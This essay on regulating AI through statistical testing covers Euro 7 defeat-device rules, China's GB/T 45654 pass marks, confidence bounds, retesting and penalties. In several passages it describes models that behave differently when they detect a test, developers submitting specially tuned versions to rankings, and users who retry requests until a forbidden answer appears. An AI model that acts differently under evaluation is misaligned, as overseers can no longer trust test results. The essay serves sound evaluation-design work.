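Euro 7 now applies to new types of car and will apply to nearly all new cars from 29 November 2027. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reports that the regulation concentrates on brakes, tyres and batteries instead of tightening carbon emission rules for exhausts. The NOx limit for diesel cars is still 80 mg/km. But in-service checks now cover cars up to ten years old or 200,000 km, twice the previous age and distance. According to a European Parliament summary, cars must also monitor their own exhaust emissions and warn the driver when these are too high.

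The Commission's 2025 regulation describes two ways a car might cheat. In "test detection", the software detects the testing equipment, for example because the instruments change the pressure at the exhaust pipe, trigger the rear parking sensors or plug into the car's diagnostic port. In "boundary detection", it detects that conditions such as temperature, altitude or trip length have moved outside the range used in official tests, and then reduces the emission controls.

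To look for boundary detection, inspectors first run the official test to confirm that the car is working properly, then vary the conditions. The regulation leaves the list of variations open so that manufacturers can't predict them. Inspectors compare the results with special technical thresholds rather than the ordinary emission limits, because they are looking for a change in behaviour that the manufacturer hasn't explained.

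Some changes are legitimate. A car may have to stop injecting a cleaning fluid when it is very cold, for instance. Manufacturers must document these exceptions, called auxiliary emission strategies, and justify them on one of four grounds:

- the safe operation of the vehicle;
- preventing sudden and irreparable damage;
- starting the engine;
- the physical limits of the emission controls.

The conditions that trigger an exception must reflect the technology's real limits, not the boundaries of the official test. Manufacturers may leave an exception out of the file if it doesn't push emissions over the limit or make the controls less effective, or if the official tests already include most of the conditions that trigger it.

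The car must also signal when an exception is active, so that an independent tester can tell a documented exception from a possible cheat. The EU introduced this indicator in an amendment to the Euro 6 rules, also on EUR-Lex. Manufacturers must identify the approved software by a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. They must also declare that the car contains no manipulation device. Under the regulation, approval of these documents does not prove that the declaration is true, so a manufacturer can't use the approved documents as a defence.

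Recognised third parties may run in-service checks and search for manipulation devices, and manufacturers must give them the technical report on the road tests free of charge within ten days. In March 2026 a UN forum considered a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to add similar provisions on manipulation to an international vehicle regulation.

Other provisions of Euro 7 rely more on trust. Manufacturers can declare that parts will last instead of proving it in a durability test at approval. They can also get Euro 7 approval without new tests for a type that meets the latest Euro 6 rules, if they declare that it complies and the testing service agrees to reuse the earlier results.

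### Cheating on AI tests

AI developers can tune a model to a published test, much as manufacturers tuned cars to the old driving cycle. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a widely used public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones, though the most advanced models showed little sign of this. Memorisation can happen without the developer intending it, because copies of a public test spread across the internet and end up in training data. A regulator can reduce the problem by using new questions, but it has to keep writing them.

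A developer can also submit a version that differs from the one people will use. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. Meta had labelled this version experimental and tuned it for conversation. The version available for public download was ranked later and came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

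If anyone can download the model, a checksum of its parameters would reveal such a switch. For a model on a company's own servers, a matching checksum shows only that the company has kept the approved file, not that the company uses it to answer users. The developer could also change the standing instructions or the filters without changing the parameters. A tester can get better evidence by using ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the approved version.

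The closest parallel to Volkswagen's software is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. A ban that required proof of intent would therefore miss many cases. The Commission's approach to Euro 7 fits AI better because it directs authorities to consider any device or strategy that makes a non-compliant vehicle appear compliant.

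A tester can look for this behaviour by giving a model the same requests in two forms, one resembling a standard test and one resembling everyday use. Suppose the model gives 2 harmful answers to 1,000 requests in the first form and 20 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Under a limit of 5%, the model would pass in both forms, but the developer should still have to explain the difference, just as a carmaker must explain a change in emissions that its documents don't mention. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

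An AI service may also behave differently at times for legitimate reasons. A chatbot might apply stricter filters to children's accounts, or use a smaller model when traffic is heavy. A rule could require the developer to document each such mode, state what triggers it and log which mode produced each answer. Otherwise a tester who found a difference couldn't tell whether it came from an approved mode or from an attempt to cheat the test.

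### Where cars are a poor guide

Cars change slowly enough to be checked over many months. Under Euro 7, in-service exhaust checks start once a car is at least six months old and has travelled at least 15,000 km. The Euro 6 rules give the authority 12 months to finish a check once it has begun. A company can replace an AI model on its own servers overnight, and may do so several times in that period. By the time a regulator finished a check on that timetable, the version it checked might no longer be in use.

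The source of variation also differs. Cars of one type vary because of manufacturing and wear, so a tester needs several. Copies of an AI model are identical when they leave the developer, so a tester needs many requests instead of many copies. Since a request costs far less than a road test, AI testers have no reason to stop at ten. However, drivers rarely try to make their cars pollute, while people deliberately attack AI models, so a measured failure rate can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

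The car rules on software updates are the closest parallel to AI. Under Euro 7, manufacturers must disclose any update that affects exhaust emission controls and document those that make the controls less effective. The authority then decides whether the approval can continue. This works because a carmaker generally knows which updates affect the exhaust system. AI developers often can't predict which behaviours an update will change, as when further training on Wikipedia articles undid the protection that circuit breaking had provided. An AI rule would therefore need to require a short test after every change to the parameters, standing instructions or filters, even if the change seems unrelated to the behaviour the rule forbids.

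## Choosing the sample size and the pass mark

AI testers can run far more trials than car inspectors, so whoever writes an AI test must decide how many questions to ask and how many bad answers to allow. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, already sets such numbers for chatbots, image generators and similar public services. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

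### The Chinese numbers

The standard lists 31 kinds of risky content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, age discrimination and invasion of privacy. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of them, and nearly the same list applies to training data. Part of the list is political censorship, but the arithmetic would be the same for any list.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
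|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all items of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
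| Personal data in the training data | 4,000 items | None without consent or another legal basis |

Both refusal tests are needed, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The 90% pass mark applies to questions written to cover the listed risks, so it doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers may be unacceptable. It also applies to the model's output before any filtering.

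China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains, and the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended one. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing of AI services with the authorities, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* classes as a business registration requirement. A company that needs to file therefore has a strong reason to meet the standard, even though it is officially optional.

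Most of the numbers are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The 90% pass mark for answers is the only one in the table that also appears as a number in the main text. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published an English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

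### How often a bad dataset passes

The best way to judge a test is to draw its error curve, which gives the chance of passing for every possible true failure rate. For the hand check of training data, a pass mark of 96% on 4,000 items allows up to 160 unacceptable items. The middle column of the table gives the chance of passing under that rule, and the last column gives the chance under a stricter rule that allows only 139.

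| True share of unacceptable items | Passes if up to 160 are allowed | Passes if up to 139 are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 3.5% | 96% | 49% |
| 4% | 52% | 5% |
| 4.5% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Under the Chinese rule, a dataset with 3% unacceptable items almost always passes and one with 5% almost never does. The results differ this sharply because the sample is large. With a sample of 400 items and the same 96% pass mark, the dataset with 5% unacceptable items would pass 21% of the time.

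The tests of the model are less precise because they use fewer questions. A model with an 11% rate of unacceptable answers has a 17% chance of passing the 1,000-question test. One that answers 7% of the questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of passing the 300-question test.

A more serious weakness of a single pass mark for all the risks together is that a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must hold at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. If it held 500, with 20 about terrorism, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the terrorism questions. The rule allows 15 failures, so a model that answered every terrorism question and refused all the others would pass about 95% of the time. A drafter who cares about one risk more than the others has to give that risk its own sample and pass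 mark.

The software check covers so many items that sampling error hardly matters. In a dataset of a billion items, the assessor would check 100 million. The result then depends on the software. A company that checks its data with the same keyword list it used to filter them will find almost nothing wrong.

### When no failures are allowed

The personal-data check can still pass a dataset with many unauthorised items, although it looks much stricter because one such item in a sample of 4,000 is enough to fail. If one item in 1,000 is unauthorised, the dataset will pass about 2% of the time, and if one in 10,000 is, it will pass 67% of the time. At the second rate, a dataset of a billion items would contain 100,000 items used without permission.

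The main text requires consent or another legal basis for all personal data, so each of those passes is a false pass. By the rule of three, a sample needs about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation when the violation rate is one in 10,000. As in the food rules on *Listeria*, the "zero" applies only to the sample.

### The observed rate or the upper confidence bound

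The Chinese rule compares the limit with the observed rate, the share of failures in the sample. The alternative is to compare it with the upper confidence bound, so that a developer passes only if the test has ruled out rates above the limit. When a test finds failures, the rule of three no longer gives that bound, but the Clopper–Pearson method does. For *x* failures in *n* trials, the one-sided 95% bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *x* failures or fewer has fallen to 5%:

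Σ<sub>*k*=0…*x*</sub> C(*n*, *k*) · *p*<sup>*k*</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. With 4,000 items, the bound stays below 4% as long as no more than 139 are unacceptable. This is where the table's last column comes from.

Moving the pass mark from 160 to 139 shifts the risk of a wrong result from the public to the developer. A dataset exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time instead of 52%, but one at 3.5%, which complies, fails about half the time. The developer can reduce this risk by using cleaner data or paying for a larger sample.

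An observed-rate rule must also set a minimum sample size, because a developer with bad data benefits from checking few items. Under a confidence-bound rule, a small sample hurts the developer, as it does the maker of a generic drug. With only 400 items, the developer could pass with at most 9 unacceptable ones, or 2.25%.

The tester still has to fix the number of trials in advance. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the Clopper–Pearson interval jumps whenever a failure appears, rather than shrinking steadily as samples accumulate. A developer allowed to stop at any moment would stop just before a jump. In their example, a model produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature controls how random the output is. A rule should therefore require testing at the settings that customers will get.

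### Guard bands

Engineers who certify scales, voltmeters and motor oil face the same choice and have standard names for the options. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, a guide that international measurement organisations wrote together. In "simple acceptance", the rule the Chinese pass marks follow, the inspector accepts an item if its measured value is within the limit. The guide also calls this "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. If the measured value is very close to the limit, accepting or rejecting the item has up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

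Under "guarded acceptance", the inspector sets the pass mark inside the limit, and the gap between the two is the guard band. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty (the typical error of the measurement), so that an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. For the hand check of training data, the standard uncertainty near the limit is about 12 items, so this would lower the pass mark from 160 to 135. The confidence-bound rule sets the mark at 139, which makes its guard band slightly narrower.

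"Guarded rejection" puts the band on the other side of the limit. JCGM 106 gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, officers should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

A rule can set one limit for approval and another for alleging a breach. A regulator might approve a dataset with up to 139 unacceptable items and accuse the developer of a breach only at 182 or more, which would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 4%. With 140 to 181 unacceptable items, the sample proves neither compliance nor violation, and the rule has to specify what happens next. JCGM 106 treats setting these limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error.

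### Stating the limit and the proof together

Environmental regulators have struggled with the same problem. In 1979 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited ozone to an expected one day a year above a set concentration. Officials checked this by counting such days over three years and allowing no more than three. If the days were independent, a city that really averaged two a year would have passed about 15% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would have failed about 35% of the time. (Hot summers bring several bad days together, which makes luck matter more.)

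In *Setting Environmental Standards* (1997), the statisticians Barnett and O'Hagan distinguished two kinds of rule. An "ideal" standard limits the true level of pollution, which nobody can observe directly. A "realizable" standard specifies a result that a sample must give, which anyone can check, but passing doesn't establish anything definite about the true level. They considered neither satisfactory and proposed a "statistically verifiable ideal standard", which states both the limit on the true level and how much statistical assurance is required that the limit is being met. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution endorsed the idea, according to *Best linear unbiased quantile estimators for environmental standards* (Barnett and Bown, 2002).

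A law that a model "must never" produce something sets an ideal standard but gives no method of proving compliance. GB/T 45654 does nearly the opposite, because it defines the acceptable rate for answers as a proportion of the *sampled* content. A model with 90% acceptable answers in the sample complies, whatever it would have scored on other questions. A rule of the kind Barnett and O'Hagan wanted would read "no more than 4% of items may be unacceptable, and the developer must show this with 95% confidence". The law doesn't need to include the pass mark, which can be calculated from that rule as at most 139 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000, or 9 in 400.

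### From two failure rates to a sample size

A drafter can calculate the sample size after choosing two rates: a good rate *a*, at which a developer should pass 95% of the time, and a bad rate *b*, at which one should pass only 5% of the time. The number of trials is roughly

*n* ≈ [1.645 · (√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + √(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*b* − *a*)]<sup>2</sup>.

For rates of 3% and 4%, this gives a sample of about 3,600. Raising the good rate to 3.5% halves the gap and increases the sample to about 15,600. The sample size therefore depends mainly on how small a difference between a good developer and a bad one the law requires the test to detect.

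The formula is too rough for rare failures, but the same idea applies. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and a careful developer's model fails 0.01% of the time. A test that requires about 3,000 clean trials will wrongly fail that developer 26% of the time. The rule could instead allow a few failures in a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show "below 0.1%" | Chance that a model with a 0.01% rate fails |
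|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 3% |

All three versions give a model at the limit a 5% chance of passing, so the change leaves the public equally protected. The difficulty is legal, as it was with the conformity factor for cars, because a regulator would be approving a model it had seen fail.

### Questions that resemble one another

All these figures assume independent trials. But test writers often produce ten versions of each question, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *r* is the correlation between results on versions of the same question. If 1,000 questions come from 100 originals and *r* is 0.3, they count as about 270 independent questions. A model that gives unacceptable answers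 12% of the time would then pass China's answer test about 16% of the time instead of 3%.

Repeating the same question causes the same problem. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job-search company's engineering blog, recommends running each test input three or five times if the tester can afford it. To calculate an interval, the analyst draws inputs at random from the test, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each input together, and recomputes the score. The analyst repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

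NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on evaluation statistics from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction. As NIST's *New Report* summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only some of those questions, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A legal limit usually concerns generalized accuracy, since the public will ask questions that weren't in the test.

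The same report uses a statistical model to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered each question about a table more consistently than each logic question. Separating the two helps a tester with a fixed budget decide whether to repeat each question more often, to account for inconsistent answers, or to add more questions, to account for variation between them.

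An earlier NIST document, AI 800-2, covers automated tests more generally. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. The guidance is voluntary and concerns how to measure and report. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) expressly excludes the interpretation of results. A regulator can borrow methods from these documents but must choose its own pass mark.

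### Graders who make mistakes

Suppose that 5% of a dataset is unacceptable and that the people checking it miss a quarter of the bad items. They will report about 3.75%, and the dataset will pass China's hand check about 81% of the time, compared with 0.2% if they caught every bad item. A larger sample makes this worse because it gives a more precise estimate of the 3.75%, not of the true 5%. With 40,000 items, the dataset would pass more than 99% of the time.

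A guard band for sampling error doesn't solve this problem. JCGM 106 assumes that the tester has already corrected for every known systematic error. If graders catch a share *s* of true failures and wrongly flag a share *f* of acceptable answers, the correction is

true rate ≈ (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The tester can estimate *s* and *f* by mixing in items whose correct verdict is already known. These estimates are also uncertain, so the guard band has to be wider.

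False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 200, about 98% of the flags will be mistakes. A zero-failure test with that grader would fail nearly every developer, so a person would need to confirm each flagged answer before it counts as a failure.

### Developers who retake the test

The 5% risk of a false pass applies to one attempt. A dataset with 4.5% unacceptable items has a 7% chance of passing China's hand check on a single attempt. If the company draws a fresh sample each time and reports only its best result, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 50%. The assessment methods in GB/T 45654 do not limit the number of attempts.

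A regulator can divide the permitted risk among the attempts. If a rule allows three attempts and caps the total risk of a false pass at 5%, each attempt can have a risk of at most 1.67%. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, each attempt then needs about 4,100 clean trials instead of 3,000, or about 5,300 if the rule allows ten attempts. The regulator can instead pool the results of every attempt on the same version of the model, so that earlier failures still count. Old results are less relevant after a real change to the model, but the developer should have to document the change.

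Developers can also train for the test. GB/T 45654 suggests that a company build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. It also requires monthly updates to the banks used for assessment. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report about Chinese agencies that prepare chatbots for the official test.

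Hiding the questions makes such preparation harder. NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 with datasets that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But a developer still learns something about the questions from each verdict, so a regulator that allows several attempts needs a new set of questions for each one.

### Users who try again

Users can repeat a request as often as the service lets them. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a forbidden answer, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> is 0.63. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be about 0.005%, and showing this would take roughly 58,000 trials without a failure. The pass mark should therefore be based on the number of attempts a persistent user could make. Limiting attempts, such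 as by suspending accounts after repeated violations, may be easier than cutting the failure rate by a factor of 20.

An average rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. One model might fail 0.1% of the time on every request, while another always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the rest. Someone who repeats a single request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the first model fail at least once, but only a 0.1% chance with the second. However, once someone publishes a request that makes the second model fail, anyone can use it.

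The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model answered fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order had reversed by 1,000 samples per request. A regulator that samples each request once could approve the less safe model for a service that allows unlimited retries.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When testers can't run the required number of trials, they can try to extrapolate from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They estimated each request's probability of success rather than recording whether it succeeded. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses every time the tester asks. For many of their experiments, they calculated it directly from the probabilities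 the model assigned to the words of a specific harmful answer.

They then looked at the ten most dangerous requests in a test of up to 1,000. The highest probability among 1,000 requests estimates what to expect from the worst request in every 1,000. After they transformed each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*), the highest values rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extended the line to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000 requests.

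Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes for the worst request, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all requests instead of the most dangerous ones.

That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but it is a poor basis for approval. A regulator that applied a guard band of a factor of ten would require a forecast below 1 in 100,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and some forecasts would still be off by more than that. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as real ones. It also uses only ten data points, so the choice of test set can change the result. The attackers simulated by Jones and colleagues don't adapt to the model's responses the way a determined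 user would, so the forecast for the worst request is too optimistic in the cases a ban on dangerous instructions is meant to cover.

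## Auditing, retesting and penalties

Besides setting a pass mark, a rule has to state the legal consequences of passing or failing the test. The simplest design makes failing the test a breach in itself, just as a camera reading above the speed limit is enough to fine a driver. This makes enforcement cheap, because nobody has to argue about the system's true failure rate. But if the limit is a 0.1% failure rate and the test requires 3,000 trials without a failure, the regulator would punish about a quarter of the developers whose systems' true failure rate was a tenth of the limit. If failing their own tests also counted as a breach, developers would have a reason not to test.

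Another design treats a failed test as grounds for suspicion and shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does something similar in lawsuits over products, including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product failed to meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

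For an AI model, the developer's proof would usually be a longer test. Under a 1% limit on failures, a model that fails 0.5% of the time complies, but it would usually fail a test that requires 300 trials without a failure. If the developer could then run a second test of 3,000 trials that allows up to 20 failures, the model would pass that test 92% of the time. The second test also helps bad models. A model exactly at the limit would pass at least one of the two tests about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for the first test alone. Requiring 500 trials without a failure in the first test would lower the 8% to about 4%.

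### Presuming that a system complies

A rule can also create a presumption of conformity when a system passes its test. The regulator then treats the system as compliant until new evidence shows otherwise. The AI Act does this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity.

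Under the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption from following standards applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the legal requirements. It is also limited to requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material are in a different part of the Act, so following a standard would not create a presumption that a provider complies with them.

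So far, the standards contain little that a tester could measure. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published one harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes that standard, which covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. A provider that follows it can show that its procedures are sound, but not how often its model fails. The Commission has also requested standards on accuracy and robustness, which are still in development. By October 2026 it had not requested any for general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice for those models gives no presumption of conformity.

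If a future standard contains a pass mark, the people who write it will decide how much harm the law accepts. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

A rule of this kind should also specify what evidence defeats the presumption. Suppose a model passed with 3,000 clean trials under a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, and a regulator later runs 10,000 more. One failure would be weak evidence of a violation, because a model that fails once in 10,000 answers, well within the limit, would produce at least one failure 63% of the time. With 16 failures, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate is above the limit.

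A company may have to change an AI system even when nobody can show that it breaks the rules. According to *Article 82*, the European Commission's online edition of that part of the AI Act, a national authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to remove the risk. The company must then correct every such system it has supplied in the EU.

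A drafter can combine all three designs by assigning a different consequence to each range of results. The table shows how this works for the hand check of 4,000 training items, with a limit of 4%.

| Unacceptable items | What the sample shows, at 95% confidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–139 | The true rate is below 4% | The regulator presumes compliance |
| 140–181 | Neither compliance nor violation | The developer must prove compliance with a larger sample |
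| 182 or more | The true rate is above 4% | Breach |

A dataset with 3.5% unacceptable items would often fall in the middle range, but it would reach 182 only about once in 3,300 samples. The developer might have to pay for more testing but would almost never be wrongly fined.

### When a system passes and one person's data still comes out

Suppose a hospital chatbot meets a limit of one identifiable patient per 1,000 records, and a patient then discovers that it recites her entire discharge letter. Her right to erasure doesn't depend on how well the company protected everyone else. On this view, a legislature that accepts an average has abolished the right for a few people, whom nobody can identify in advance.

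One reply is that the statistical test should decide only whether the state punishes the developer. A developer that did everything the test required may not deserve a fine, but it still owes the patient a correction and compensation. The European Union took a similar approach to AI-generated intimate images. A recital to its July 2026 amendments preserves people's remedies under national law for violations of their image, privacy and dignity. Those remedies matter to victims because any fines the Commission's AI Office collects go into the EU budget.

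For the reply to work, the law should state that passing the test protects a developer from public penalties but doesn't affect individual claims. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. If the new law instead stated that a developer who passes has fulfilled its duty to erase, the developer could argue that there was no infringement and that it owes the patient nothing.

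Compensation can't make a diagnosis secret again, and most victims will never learn that they have a claim. If a chatbot reveals the diagnoses of 1,000 patients, 20 of them find out, and each receives €5,000, the company pays €100,000, probably far less than retraining the chatbot would cost. Individual claims therefore can't replace a limit on the overall rate of disclosures.

A patient who claims that a chatbot memorized her medical records needs simpler evidence than an auditor does, because she doesn't have to estimate a rate. She does have to rule out a lucky guess. The chatbot could correctly say by chance that she has a condition that affects one adult in ten, so stronger evidence would be a page of her discharge letter, which it couldn't produce by guessing. But it may have found the letter through a web search rather than reproduced it from its training data. The developer has the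 logs that would settle this, so it makes sense to require the developer to prove where the text came from.

The developer can correct the problem without retraining the model at once. It could block the letter with a filter within days, leave her record out of the next version, and test both versions with the text that leaked. It should also look for other patients in the same position. If the model memorised her letter because the training data contained several copies of it, other duplicated letters are probably at risk too.

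### Who tests, and with what access

What a tester can establish depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access to | What the tester can check |
|---|---|
| A customer account | How often the live service fails, and whether it behaves like the approved version |
| The parameters | The exact probability of a known passage, and how quickly further training restores a capability |
| Training records and logs | Whether the developer left out a person's data, and which mode of the service produced an answer |
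| A reference model | Whether the remaining difference is within the margin |

The developer has the first three kinds of access and can test every day, but it also gains the most from passing. An outside auditor is more independent, though less so if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

The EU's amendments partly address this for high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office. The provider applies to the Commission, which must delegate the testing to a notified body, an organisation officially approved for such work. The provider pays the body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the job away immediately if the body does it badly. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the company.

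American arrangements are looser. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit of internal controls also examines how a company manages its work, rather than testing whether its model reaches a pass mark.

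Regulators have the most independence but usually the fewest engineers. The AI Office supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75a of the AI Act gives it extensive powers over these companies. It can:

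- order a company to provide access to its system and explain how it works;
- require a company to keep data and documents that may be needed as evidence;
- inspect remotely or on site, copy records, question staff and seal premises;
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

The power to enter premises applies only within the EU, and many developers keep their engineers and computers elsewhere. The power to order access matters more for regulating these developers. A drafter could list what access includes, such as running the tester's own code on the model's parameters, because a developer might otherwise provide only an ordinary account and a presentation.

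A regulator with few staff can still check developers' reports by repeating a random sample of the tests. If it repeats 10% of the tests, and a repeat always exposes a false report, a developer who files ten false reports has a 65% chance of getting caught. The developer mustn't know in advance which tests the regulator will repeat.

### When to test again

A pass applies to the version of the system tested and the attacks known at the time. Under the EU's amendments, high-risk systems already on the market when the main requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company could therefore avoid testing by leaving an old system unchanged, even as attackers learn to defeat it. What counts as a significant change is also open to dispute.

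Requiring a short test after every update avoids that dispute, but compliant models will sometimes fail by chance. If a compliant model has a 3% chance of failing each test and the developer updates it weekly, it has about an 80% chance of failing at least once in a year. A failed short test should therefore trigger a longer test rather than a fine.

A new attack should trigger a retest even when the model hasn't changed. Article 75b lets the AI Office close a case by making a company's promises legally binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company broke its promises or supplied misleading information, for instance by submitting a specially prepared version of its model, or if the facts behind the decision have materially changed. A newly published attack arguably counts as a material change, but a company could reply that its system is the same as before. A rule can avoid this argument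 by naming new attacks as a trigger and giving the developer a fixed number of days to repeat the test with them.

Incidents are harder to use as a trigger because some failures are expected. If a service receives a million relevant requests a month, the failure limit is 0.01%, and users report one failure in 100, a model exactly at the limit would lead to about one report a month. Four or more reports in a month would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so four would be a sensible trigger. For a severe failure, such as complete instructions for making a poison, one report should be enough.

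An expiry date means a system must be retested even if none of the other triggers applies. The developer then has to show that its system still passes, so the regulator doesn't have to find a reason to reopen the case. Under the AI Act, certificates for high-risk systems can last four or five years, depending on the type of system. That suits a medical device with a fixed design better than a chatbot whose attackers share new methods every week.

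### Two cases about numbers

American authorities have already taken action over numerical claims about AI, although both cases below concerned advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false or misleading statements) of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

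To support its advertised rate, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination, by the rule of three. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each summary would need about 25 years of full-time work. Even at the advertised rate, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations.

The Texas attorney general found Pieces's advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure matters because a company that defines "severe" narrowly enough can truthfully advertise almost any rate. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000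 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement imposed none. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported its rate accurately, and because the case settled, no court decided who was right.

The second case involved a much larger gap. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. It alleged that the company had trained or adapted the model only for academic writing, so the advertised figure didn't apply to the texts most customers would check. Testing twenty texts would usually be enough to tell a detector with 98% accuracy from one with 53%.

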